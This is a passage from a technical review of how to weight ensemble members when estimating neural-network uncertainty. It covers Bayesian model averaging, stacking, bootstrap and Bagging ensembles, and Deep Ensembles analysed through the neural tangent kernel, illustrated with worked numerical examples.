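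The same mistake can occur when training selects the ensemble's members. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* warns that training may discard competing networks within a basin in favour of a local maximum with only slightly higher posterior probability. That maximum can represent the basin's predictions well but still be a poor guide to the basin's total probability.

If every run converges exactly to a minimum, q(θ) consists of point masses and the ratio of densities has no finite value. The modeller would then have to weight whole basins, as in the two-basin example.

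### Importance weights for a seismic ensemble

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Inversion Through Integrated Importance Sampling and Ensemble Methods*, Qu, Araya-Polo and Demanet (2024) tried to compute the full ratio for a Deep Ensemble. Their networks convert recordings of seismic waves into maps of underground wave speed, and several maps may explain the same recordings. They argue that nothing guarantees that an ordinary ensemble's deviations "bear any resemblance to the Bayesian truth".

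Their method tracks q(θ) during training. It starts from parameters spread uniformly over a bounded region, so the initial density is known. Each step of gradient descent moves neighbouring settings closer together or further apart, which raises or lowers the density around them. For very small steps, the density along one training path after time t is

log q_t(θ(t)) = log q₀(θ(0)) + ∫ tr H(θ(s)) ds

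H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and tr H, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. Paths converge quickly in a sharply curved basin, so the density there rises and the importance weight falls. The weights therefore partly account for volume. Computing tr H exactly takes too much computation, so Qu and colleagues approximate it with Hutchinson's estimator, a randomised method.

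After long training, the formula can give one member of a small ensemble almost all the weight, even when the members fit the data equally well. Suppose two members have the same loss, but tr H is 10 for one and 11 for the other throughout training. After a training time of 5 (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), their weights differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. After a time of 10, they differ by a factor of about 22,000.

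Training for too long can concentrate q(θ) so tightly around the minima that the ensemble no longer covers the posterior. Qu and colleagues say that their weights restore convergence to the correct values as the ensemble grows, but training must stop before that coverage is lost.

The experiments used 600 simulated pairs of recordings and maps for training and 36 for testing, with ensembles of up to 50 members. Qu and colleagues show the weights for a 20-member ensemble but don't numerically compare weighted and equal-weight uncertainty. The networks were also trained with dropout, whereas the density formula assumes noiseless descent. The researchers warn that estimating the curvature is computationally demanding and advise checking whether the method suits a problem before adopting it. The work shows how a modeller might calculate importance weights, but it doesn't show that the weights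 improve the intervals.

### Weighting dropout masks by loss

MC Dropout gives every mask the same weight. Kachman, Moshkovitz and Rosen-Zvi (2019), in *Novel Uncertainty Framework for Deep Learning Ensembles*, call this uniform averaging "only a crude estimation", because the networks produced by different masks can have losses that differ by a factor of ten. They propose weights that decrease exponentially as the loss increases.

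They derive the weights from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over masks with a given average loss and a given average number of active units, they choose the one that is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. The answer is the Gibbs distribution from statistical mechanics:

pᵢ ∝ exp(−βLᵢ − ηnᵢ)

Lᵢ is the loss under mask i, nᵢ is the number of units left on, and β and η control how strongly Lᵢ and nᵢ, respectively, affect the weight. Setting β and η to zero gives equal weights. If Lᵢ were the average negative log-likelihood over N training records, setting β = N and η = 0 would give likelihood weights.

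Intermediate values of β make the weights less extreme. In the three-member example, setting β to a tenth of its full value gives weights of 40%, 36% and 24%. The spread is then 2.40, compared with 2.62 for equal weights and 0.60 for full likelihood weights. The choice of β can therefore affect the reported uncertainty more than the choice of whether to weight at all.

There are far too many masks to list, so Kachman and colleagues sample them with a random walk that usually moves towards lower loss. They measure uncertainty by the variance of the loss along the walk. At test time, however, they evaluate the loss against randomly generated labels, so their weights are not based on the likelihood of the training data.

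When labels are drawn uniformly at random, a low expected loss indicates low confidence rather than accuracy. With ten classes, a network that gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 whichever label is drawn. A network that gives 99.1% to one class and 0.1% to each of the others has an expected loss of 6.2, even if its most probable class is correct. Exponential weighting based on this loss therefore gives more weight to the less confident network.

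Kachman and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. Their algorithm lets a classifier answer "don't know", and they report state-of-the-art results on public benchmarks. These results support using the variance of the loss as a warning signal, but they don't test likelihood weighting.

### Why Bayesian averaging can lose to a simple vote

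Researchers had already found problems with likelihood-based weights in older kinds of ensemble. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos (2000) compared Bagging and another simple method with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability. This is proportional to the model's likelihood when the prior is uniform. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates, which Domingos traced to overfitting. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) gives the average accuracies for his 26 datasets as 76.55% for Bayesian averaging, 78.68% for Bagging and 76.89% for a single classifier.

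They illustrate the cause with two classifiers tested on 100 examples. One gets 95 right and the other gets 94. If each classifier's error rate serves as its noise rate, the likelihoods are 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵ and 0.94⁹⁴ × 0.06⁶. One extra correct answer makes the first classifier 17 times as likely and gives it about 94% of the weight.

Monteith and colleagues also tested the weights directly by training ten decision trees for Bagging on each of 50 datasets, then reweighting the same trees by their posterior probabilities. Average accuracy fell from 82.79% to 81.64%. Two datasets account for about 70% of that drop, and on one of them accuracy fell from 60% to 31%. On most of the others, the two methods had similar accuracy. This suggests occasional severe failures more than a steady loss. The test concerns the accuracy of decision trees, not the uncertainty of neural networks.

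Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, argues that Domingos's result is not a flaw in Bayesian averaging. He calls the method "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one candidate generated all the data, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, that uncertainty disappears and one candidate gets all the weight. If no candidate is correct, a combination may be better than any of them, but Bayesian averaging isn't designed to find it.

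His example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each candidate classifier labels a point "o" if it lies inside one particular circle, so an equal vote is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging shifts from a nearly equal vote towards the circle that fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls.

Minka notes that this eventually happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%. If the assumed noise rate is 20%, each extra correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The better classifier gets one more answer right per 10,000 examples on average, so the expected log odds reach log(100), or odds of 100 to 1, after about 33,000 examples.

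His remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of classifiers instead of single classifiers. Monteith and colleagues tried 59,049 weightings of their ten trees and averaged the resulting combinations, weighting each by its posterior probability. Average accuracy rose to 83.93%, higher than with bagging or ordinary Bayesian averaging.

### The Bernstein–von Mises argument

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, extend Minka's argument to neural networks with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under certain conditions, the theorem implies that for large N the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood parameters:

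p(θ|D) ≈ Normal(θ̂, I⁻¹/N)

The Fisher information I measures how much information one record typically provides about the parameters. Quadrupling the number of records halves the posterior's standard deviation. Networks drawn from a narrow posterior make similar predictions and errors, so averaging them cancels few of the errors. Likelihood weights on a fixed set of networks concentrate even faster, because doubling the data roughly squares the ratio of two members' weights.

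The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary neural networks. It requires different parameters to give different functions, and networks with interchangeable hidden units don't meet this condition. It also requires the Fisher information matrix to be invertible, which redundant parameters can prevent. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the limit may matter little in practice if one large network can already come close to the best possible function, but they maintain that posterior draws will tend to be similar even with a finite dataset.

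Some concentration of the posterior is desirable because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. But when no network in the model can represent the truth, the posterior becomes increasingly certain about the best available approximation, even though that approximation's predictions remain wrong.

Hauptvogel and Igel tested the argument on film reviews (IMDB), two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and retinal scans (EyePACS). They trained between 10 and 50 networks per setting, formed ensembles by drawing from these at random, and averaged the results of five such ensembles. They took the accuracies of the Bayesian methods from earlier papers. The numbers of members are in brackets:

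| Dataset and network | Equal-weight Deep Ensemble | Bayesian reference |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN LSTM | 0.871 (40) | 0.870 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.938 (24) | 0.936 (27) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.956 (20) | 0.955 (10) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.967 (24) | 0.967 (10) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.794 (24) | 0.781 (10) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.830 (24) | 0.828 (10) |
| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 0.910 (8) | 0.909 (5) |

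Apart from the 1.3-point advantage on CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, the differences are at most 0.2 points. The equal-weight ensembles usually had more members, which helped them, but in several of the photograph tests the Bayesian methods started from trained networks that were more accurate than Hauptvogel and Igel's.

These figures measure accuracy, not uncertainty, and Hauptvogel and Igel say that Bayesian averaging can improve calibration. The figures also don't isolate the effect of weighting, because a Bayesian ensemble of this kind averages its sampled networks equally too. The comparison is mainly between two ways of obtaining members. It supports ordinary Deep Ensembles as a strong choice for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether their spread is wide enough.

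### Fitting weights on held-out data

A modeller can avoid using the training data twice by choosing weights on records that the members haven't seen. Stacking does this by maximising the log-likelihood of the combined prediction:

maximise Σₙ log [w₁ p(yₙ|xₙ,θ₁) + … + w_M p(yₙ|xₙ,θ_M)]

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. In cross-validation, the modeller refits each member without record n, or approximates that refit, and then scores it on that record, so every record can serve as held-out data.

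Stacking differs from likelihood weighting even on the same held-out records. Suppose member A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 60 records and 0.1 on another 40, while B gives it 0.1 on the 60 and 0.9 on the 40. A's likelihood is 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, times B's, so likelihood weighting gives A almost all the weight. Stacking keeps B because B does well where A does badly. It gives A 62.5% of the weight and B 37.5%, so that the combined prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on the 60 records and 0.4 on the 40, matching each group's share of the total.

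Sheinkman and Wade fitted the same small Bayesian network to a simulated curve from ten random starting points, then combined the fits using pseudo-BMA, stacking or equal weights. The test inputs lay outside the range of the training data. Pseudo-BMA scores each fit by cross-validation and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of its total score. It failed, in their words, "to capture any uncertainty", and predicted less accurately than stacking and equal weights, which gave similar results.

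Held-out data don't prevent the weights from collapsing onto one member. With 370 training records, as in this experiment, an average advantage of 0.01 nats per record weights one member over another by 40 to 1. In the experiment, equal weights did better than exponential weights on the same fits. However, the experiment covers only one simple curve, and none of the three methods improved the uncertainty when Sheinkman and Wade applied them to HMC runs instead.

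For classification, Hauptvogel and Igel fit weights with the tandem loss, the probability that two members are both wrong about the same example. They use it within a PAC-Bayesian bound, a guarantee on the ensemble's error that holds with a chosen probability. Leaving out terms that allow for limited data, the bound is

error of the weighted vote ≤ 4 Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ × P(members i and j are both wrong)

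At most one of Minka's circles is wrong at any point, so the tandem loss of two different circles is zero. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the double sum is 0.2 when one circle has all the weight, but 0.067 when all three have equal weight. Minimising the sum therefore gives the circles equal weight. A bound based only on individual errors favours the single best member, and in Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, minimising such a bound put all the weight on one network.

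They fitted the weights on half of the held-out data, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. With one finished network per training run, the fitted weights changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points from equal weights. The fitted weights helped more when the ensemble included networks saved earlier in training. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, adding these weaker networks lowered the accuracy of the equal-weight ensemble from 0.794 to 0.780, while the tandem weights kept it at 0.793. Unequal weights seem most useful when members differ clearly in quality, which is less common in a standard Deep Ensemble.

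Using the same weights for all inputs may also be too restrictive, because one network may predict early rides better and another may do better at rush hour. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) therefore makes the weights depend on the input x, using a posterior over which network is most plausible at each x. However, the modeller must then use limited data to learn how the weights vary with x.

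Most methods ignore the uncertainty in the weights themselves. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles* (Benevedes and Thaler, 2025) bases its uncertainty estimate on it. The networks estimate the ratio of two probability densities, a common task in particle physics. The method models the logarithm of this ratio as a weighted sum of network outputs, fits the weights to data, and calculates how precisely the data determine them.

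The resulting intervals depend on the uncertainty of the fitted weights instead of the spread of the members. The intervals had the desired coverage in a simulated test that estimated the fraction of particle jets produced by quarks. The theory assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the true ratio exactly and that the networks are fixed when the modeller fits the weights. Benevedes and Thaler suggest training the networks and fitting the weights on separate datasets to satisfy the second assumption. More data can make the weights precise but cannot correct an error that every weighted combination of the networks shares.

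## What the spread of a Bagging ensemble measures

Bagging trains each network on a random resample of the training data and weights the networks equally. The spread of their predictions estimates how much a network's prediction would change if it were trained on another dataset of the same size from the same source. Under some conditions this spread matches the spread of a posterior, but neural networks often violate those conditions.

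### What a resample contains

For each member, the modeller draws N records with replacement from the N training records. A single draw misses a given record with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability

(1 − 1/N)^N → 1/e ≈ 0.368 as N grows

The 63% share of distinct records mentioned earlier comes from this limit, which is 63.2% to one decimal place. The limit is a good approximation even for small datasets, since the share is 65.1% for N = 10 and 63.3% for N = 256. In a resample of a large dataset, about 37% of the original records appear once, 18% appear twice and 8% appear more often. Training on a resample is the same as training on the full dataset with random whole-number weights, where a ride drawn twice has a weight of two in the loss and a ride that was not drawn has a weight of zero.

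### How predictions vary across datasets

Bagging applies the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap treats the observed data as a stand-in for the unknown source, so that variation between resamples approximates variation between datasets drawn from that source. *Uncertainty Quantification* (Lopes, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reviews the bootstrap's history.

Suppose the commuter could repeat her year of 256 rides many times. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, her average ride time would have a standard deviation of 4/√256 = 0.25 minutes across those repetitions. She has only one log, but the averages of resamples from it also have a standard deviation of about 0.25 minutes.

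This is a frequentist quantity because it treats the true average as fixed and the data as varying. A posterior instead describes uncertainty about the true average given the one log she has. In this example, with a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is also 0.25 minutes.

They also agree in more complicated models when the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem hold and N is large. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) illustrates this with a two-parameter logistic regression, in which 100 posterior draws and 100 bootstrap fits gave very similar predictions and nearly identical estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

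### Random weights on records, equal weights on networks

In 1981, Rubin introduced a Bayesian version of the bootstrap that replaces the whole-number weights with continuous ones. The modeller draws N exponential random numbers and divides each by their sum. The resulting weights follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, which is uniform over all sets of N non-negative weights that sum to one. Each set of weights is a posterior draw of the unknown data distribution, under a prior with almost no information.

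Newton and Raftery extended this to parametric models in 1994 with the weighted likelihood bootstrap. For each member, the modeller draws weights g₁, …, g_N, scaled to sum to N, and finds the parameters that maximise

p(y₁|x₁,θ)^g₁ × p(y₂|x₂,θ)^g₂ × … × p(y_N|x_N,θ)^g_N

In his doctoral thesis, *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*, Newton contrasts the ordinary bootstrap, which simulates data that might have been observed, with his own version, which simulates parameters of distributions that might have generated the data.

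Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, replace the log-likelihood with any loss ℓ. Each member then minimises

g₁ ℓ(θ, record 1) + g₂ ℓ(θ, record 2) + … + g_N ℓ(θ, record N)

They call this the loss-likelihood bootstrap. Let F be the unknown distribution of rides, and let θ(F) be the parameters with the lowest expected loss under F. A random set of weights on the observed rides defines a posterior draw of F, so the parameters that minimise the weighted loss are a posterior draw of θ(F). Independent posterior draws should count equally in the average, as in the two-network example earlier. This justifies giving each network a weight of 1/M without assuming that the fitted networks have equal likelihoods.

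The bootstrap does not need a correct model of the noise. Suppose the commuter's model assumes a standard deviation of 4 minutes, but the true value is 8. The ordinary posterior for the average of 256 rides has a standard deviation of 4/√256 = 0.25 minutes, which is too small. The bootstrap gives the correct value, 8/√256 = 0.5 minutes. In this example, equally weighted bootstrap fits therefore give a better estimate of the uncertainty than an exact posterior from the wrong model.

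For large N, Lyddon and colleagues give the general covariance matrices of the two distributions:

bootstrap: J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ / N  ordinary posterior: J⁻¹ / N

ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, J is the average of its second-derivative matrix, and I is the average outer product of ℓ's gradient with itself (for one parameter, the average squared gradient). When the model is correct, I equals J and the covariances match. In the example, J is 1/16 and I is 1/4, which gives the standard deviations above. Lyddon and colleagues use the difference to decide how much to discount the likelihood in a Bayesian analysis. For the commuter, their formula raises the likelihood to the power 1/4, which increases the posterior standard deviation to 0.5 minutes.

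Adding likelihood-based weights to bootstrap fits can greatly reduce the coverage of their intervals. Lopes and colleagues simulated 1,000 skewed datasets at each of several sample sizes and computed 95% intervals for the mean. With 1,000 records per dataset, intervals from Efron's bootstrap contained the true mean 92.9% of the time. Intervals from a version that resampled its fits according to approximate importance weights contained it 10.7% of the time, even though that version's parametric model was correct.

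These weights depend on the difference between a fit's log-likelihood on the full data and its log-likelihood on its own resample. With 1,000 records, that difference varies by more than 20 nats across resamples, so a few fits get nearly all the weight. The experiment is evidence against this approximation, but not against exact importance weights, which would divide by the density of the fits.

### Conditions that neural networks break

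The large-sample results require independent records, many records per parameter, a smooth loss, and a single best parameter setting that each training run finds. The match with an ordinary posterior also requires a correct model. Newton, Polson and Xu (2020) describe the weighted likelihood bootstrap as suited to relatively simple models. They extend it to models with a penalty on the parameters, such as those used in deep learning, by giving the penalty a random weight too.

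A neural network's loss may have many minima, and training may stop before reaching any of them. A member is then no longer an exact draw of θ(F), and its prediction depends partly on the random seed. Stopping early may also make the members too similar. *Modeling Sampling Distributions of Test Statistics with Autograd* (2024) trained 200 small networks on different resamples and found a much smaller spread than with the other methods it tried. The paper lists insufficient training as one possible cause.

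A very flexible network can have zero squared error on every record, in which case it minimises the weighted loss for every set of positive weights. Changing Rubin's weights then does not change the set of best networks, and the theory no longer determines which of them training will find. Ordinary resampling still has an effect because it gives some records a weight of zero.

### Why the spread can be too narrow

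Resampling cannot produce an event that is missing from the data. Suppose the commuter's bus breaks down on one ride in 500, adding an hour. A log of 256 rides has a 60% chance of containing no breakdown. If the log contains none, neither does any resample, so the members have no evidence from which to learn the risk. Yet observing zero breakdowns in 256 rides is compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%, the upper limit of a standard 95% interval.

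Rubin raised this objection to his own method, the Bayesian bootstrap. Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, quotes him asking whether it is reasonable to use a model that "effectively assumes all possible distinct values" have been observed. Aitkin then tested the method on 1,000 samples of 40 family incomes. Its 95% intervals covered the true mean in 92.7% of samples, compared with 93.3% for Efron's bootstrap and 94.5% for intervals based on a normal distribution. The assumption did little harm there, but unseen values affect the probability of a rare event much more than they affect a mean.

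*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows the same problem with neural networks in a small experiment. The training data had 11 evenly spaced inputs, with a target of zero at the first ten and a positive target at the last. About 35% of resamples omit the last record, so the members disagreed widely about inputs further to the right. On the left, the targets were zero in every resample, so the ensemble had almost no uncertainty there, however far the input was from the data. An ensemble trained without resampling had almost no uncertainty on either side. The paper proposes adding a different fixed random function to each member, so that members can disagree even where their training data would not make them differ.

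Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, can also make the members' predictions too similar. Suppose early rides take 10 minutes longer than other rides, and the commuter has logged 16 of them. If the average of the other rides is known, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 4/√16 = 1 minute. A penalty that halves the estimate also halves its standard deviation. The members then predict a difference of about 5 minutes with a spread of 0.5, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 6 minutes. This interval excludes the true difference of 10 minutes because the spread measures variance but not bias. *Position* (2025) argues that such bias can seriously distort uncertainty estimates even when the network can represent the true function.

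Resampling can add to this bias. In ridge regression, which penalises squared parameters, the estimate for a single input shrinks to roughly s/(s + λ) of its unpenalised value, where s measures how much the input varies in the data and λ is the strength of the penalty. If s equals λ, this fraction is 0.5. If s is 50% lower in half the resamples and 50% higher in the other half, the fractions are 0.33 and 0.60, which average 0.47, so the averaged estimate is further from the truth than the original. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows this effect mathematically for one and two parameters.

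Errors in the data can also affect every member. If the commuter's watch adds two minutes to every ride, every resample contains the same error. Adding members would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not reveal this error.

### Why the spread can be too wide

Both resampling and Rubin's continuous weights reduce the information available to each member. By the effective sample size formula applied earlier to members, a randomly weighted dataset of N records carries only about as much information as N/2 equally weighted ones. For a simple average, this produces the right amount of variation. But in a model with many parameters, losing distinct records can make the fits much less stable than a fit to the full dataset. For example, a model with 50 parameters has two records per parameter in a dataset of 100, but only about 1.3 distinct ones in a resample.

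*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) measured the effect in linear regression. In one comparison, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of a coefficient by a factor of about 1.3 for least squares and about 2 for two losses that are less sensitive to outliers. When there were half as many parameters as records, the 95% intervals almost never missed the true value. The factors need not be the same for neural networks, which are not linear, but the results show that resampling does not always understate uncertainty.

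The spread can also overstate how much the ensemble's average prediction varies. Suppose different datasets contribute a variance of 4 to a single network's prediction, and different random seeds contribute 5. The members' spread is then √9 = 3 minutes. Averaging 50 members reduces the seed variance to 0.1 but leaves the dataset variance at roughly 4, so the average varies by only about √4.1 = 2.0 minutes.

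### Resampling compared with changing the seed

Jain and Bates measured how much resampling adds to the variation from random seeds alone, which is the only source of disagreement in a Deep Ensemble. They studied classifiers, using mutual information as their measure of epistemic uncertainty:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. In a two-class problem, if one network gives a class 90% and the other gives it 10%, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both give it 50%, the mutual information is zero because their predictions are the same, even though the outcome is uncertain. For small disagreements, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities.

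For three of the four datasets, they made ten randomly weighted versions of the training data and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They also trained an ordinary Deep Ensemble of ten networks on the original data. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, they used four instead of ten throughout. They chose Rubin's weights over ordinary resampling so that every network would see every record.

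They then divided the bootstrap's mutual information into a part due to seeds and a part due to reweighting the data:

| Dataset | Reweighting part ÷ seed part | Deep Ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of Deep Ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News, articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

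The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across test examples. Seeds accounted for most of the uncertainty on every dataset, and the Deep Ensemble closely reproduced that part. Dividing its estimate by the sum of both parts suggests that it captured about 78% of the bootstrap's mutual information on CIFAR-10 but about 54% on the skin lesion dataset, which had only 900 training images. Mutual information behaves like a variance, so the corresponding spreads would be about 12% and 27% narrower than the bootstrap's.

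The data may contribute even less than the table suggests. Averaging ten networks leaves about a tenth of the seed variance, and the calculation counts it as an effect of reweighting. If every network had its own seed, this would add about 0.10 to the first ratio, or 0.25 for ImageNet, which has four networks. Subtracting this would lower the ImageNet figure from 0.50 to about 0.25.

Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows, and conclude that Deep Ensembles work because they capture most of a valid estimate. The proof assumes a correct model with a single best setting of the parameters, which they concede is doubtful for neural networks. If training always found that setting, changing the seed would have no effect and all the spread would come from the data. But in the experiments, seeds cause most of the spread, and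 the theorem does not establish that this spread is the right size.

### Why resampling did not improve Deep Ensembles

According to *Deep Ensembles* (2019), the bootstrap was the original theoretical motivation for Deep Ensembles, but ensembles that varied only the random initialisation also performed well. Caldeira and Nord note in *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw performance deteriorate when they added Bagging. Caldeira and Nord saw no improvement from Bagging when they used networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from simulated pendulum measurements. Their 90,000 training examples left little uncertainty from limited data for resampling to reveal.

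A common explanation for why bootstrapped deep ensembles did no better than simpler ones was that each network was trained on too few distinct records. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and found that bootstrap ensembles had no advantage over simpler baselines even after adjusting for the share of distinct records. They questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning. But their experiments used small ensembles and problems with little noise, so the finding may not extend to small, noisy datasets.

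Jain and Bates's results suggest why resampling often brings no gain. Randomly weighting the data lowered the average accuracy of a single network from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 51% on ImageNet. Bagging thus makes each member less accurate in order to capture the disagreement due to the data, which was smaller than the disagreement due to the seeds on all four datasets. Bagging can help more on small datasets like the skin lesions, where the data contributed about half as much disagreement as the seeds and accuracy fell only slightly.

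## What the spread of a Deep Ensemble measures

The spread of a Deep Ensemble measures how much a trained network's predictions depend on its random seed. Every member trains on the same records, so the spread doesn't include the variation between datasets that Bagging estimates. For very wide networks, researchers can calculate this spread and compare it with the spread of a posterior.

### The recipe

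In the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the members differ only in their starting parameters and the order of their training records. The modeller can also train on a shifted copy of each record, with every input moved by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. This makes the predictions smoother around the training data. The ensemble's predictive distribution is the equal-weight mixture of the members' Gaussians. To make intervals easy to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace this mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

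Lakshminarayanan et al. (2017) randomized each network's initial weights and the order of its training data because this worked well in experiments. They note that it isn't obvious when or why such an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates.

If the loss has a single minimum that training always finds, the seed has no effect. For example, if the commuter estimates only the average duration of a five o'clock ride by minimising squared error, the ensemble's spread is zero whether she has logged two rides or two thousand. Neural networks trained on the same data disagree only because the result of training depends on where it starts.

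### The infinite-width calculation

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) calculates this dependence for networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, an untrained network with random parameters is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs.

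The calculation uses two kernels:

- **K(x,x′)**, the neural network Gaussian process kernel, is the covariance, across random starts, between an untrained network's outputs at x and x′.
- **Θ(x,x′)**, the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at x and x′. It determines how much a training step that corrects the prediction at x′ also changes the prediction at x.

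In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. It is the sum Θ = K + U, where K comes from the parameters of the output layer and U comes from those of all the earlier layers.

Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets and f₀ the untrained network. If training on squared error continues until the network fits every target, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + a(x) [Y − f₀(X)], where a(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹

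The network keeps its starting function and adds a correction, which spreads the initial errors at the training inputs to other inputs. Averaged over random starts, the prediction is a(x)Y. What differs between members is f₀(x) − a(x)f₀(X), the part of the starting function that training did not remove. Its variance is

ensemble variance = K(x,x) − 2a(x)K(X,x) + a(x)K(X,X)a(x)ᵀ

### The missing term

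A Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ has the same average prediction, a(x)Y, once it has observed the data. Its posterior variance is Θ(x,x) − a(x)Θ(X,x), which equals the expression above with Θ in place of K. Since Θ = K + U, the ensemble variance falls short of it by

U(x,x) − 2a(x)U(X,x) + a(x)U(X,X)a(x)ᵀ

This is itself a variance, so it can't be negative. The members' initial functions have covariance K, but training adjusts every layer and generalises according to Θ. The initial functions therefore lack the variation that would match the earlier layers' contribution to Θ.

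Suppose the commuter has logged one ride at eight o'clock and wants a prediction for five o'clock. The networks predict how far a ride will deviate from her usual duration, and the kernels have these invented values, in minutes²:

| Kernel | Variance at each hour | Covariance between the hours |
|---|---|---|
| K, output layer | 9 | 6 |
| U, earlier layers | 9 | 3 |
| Θ, all layers | 18 | 9 |

Here a = 9/18 = 0.5, so the prediction for five o'clock moves half as far as the prediction for eight. The ensemble variance is 9 − 6 + 2.25 = 5.25, a spread of 2.3 minutes. The missing term is 9 − 3 + 2.25 = 8.25. Adding the two gives a posterior variance of 13.5, a standard deviation of 3.7 minutes, so the ensemble's spread is 38% narrower than the posterior's.

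But the comparison depends on the prior. If the modeller uses the distribution of starting parameters as the prior, the prior over functions has kernel K, not Θ. The posterior variance is then 9 − 6²/9 = 5, slightly less than the ensemble's. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the ensemble variance is always at least as large as the posterior variance under K and at most as large as that under Θ. The case for using Θ as the reference is that its posterior has the same mean as the ensemble. Neither prior guarantees good coverage, though, and He and colleagues concede that they can't say in general when the wider predictions will be better.

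### Adding a fixed random function

Their remedy is to add a random function δ(x) to each member and keep it fixed during training. The modeller draws a second set of random parameters, θ*, sets those of the output layer to zero, and computes

δ(x) = ∇f(x,θ₀) · θ*

where θ₀ are the member's own starting parameters. In a very wide network, δ has covariance U and is independent of f₀, so f₀ + δ has covariance Θ. The modeller then trains the network so that the sum of its output and δ fits the data. In the example, δ supplies the missing 8.25 and each member becomes an exact posterior draw under Θ. Equal weights are then correct. He and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

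They tested this on 20 points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the modified ensemble matched the calculated posterior variance under Θ, and the ordinary ensemble was overconfident away from the data. In a larger test, they trained on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset and predicted delays at five later points in the data. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than an ordinary one when conditions had changed little, but better as the changes grew.

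Results on images were mixed. After training on handwritten digits, the modified ensembles had an error rate on new digits about 0.2 percentage points higher than the other ensembles. Pictures of letters were then mixed in, and every answer to those counted as wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower than the others. The ensembles showed no clear difference on small colour photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers.

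The theory assumes the parameters barely move during training, so the hidden layers don't learn new features. Practical networks often learn features, which may explain part of the difference between the toy problem and the photographs.

### An exact case with equal weights

The repair works because a very wide network behaves like a linear model of its parameters. For linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, there is a simple way to obtain exact posterior draws by training, which *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves as a lemma. Let the noise variance be σ² and the prior variance of each parameter be λ. For each member, the modeller takes three steps:

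1. Add new Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every target yₙ, giving ỹₙ.
2. Draw an anchor θ̃ from the prior.
3. Find the θ that minimises Σ (ỹₙ − f_θ(xₙ))² + (σ²/λ) |θ − θ̃|².

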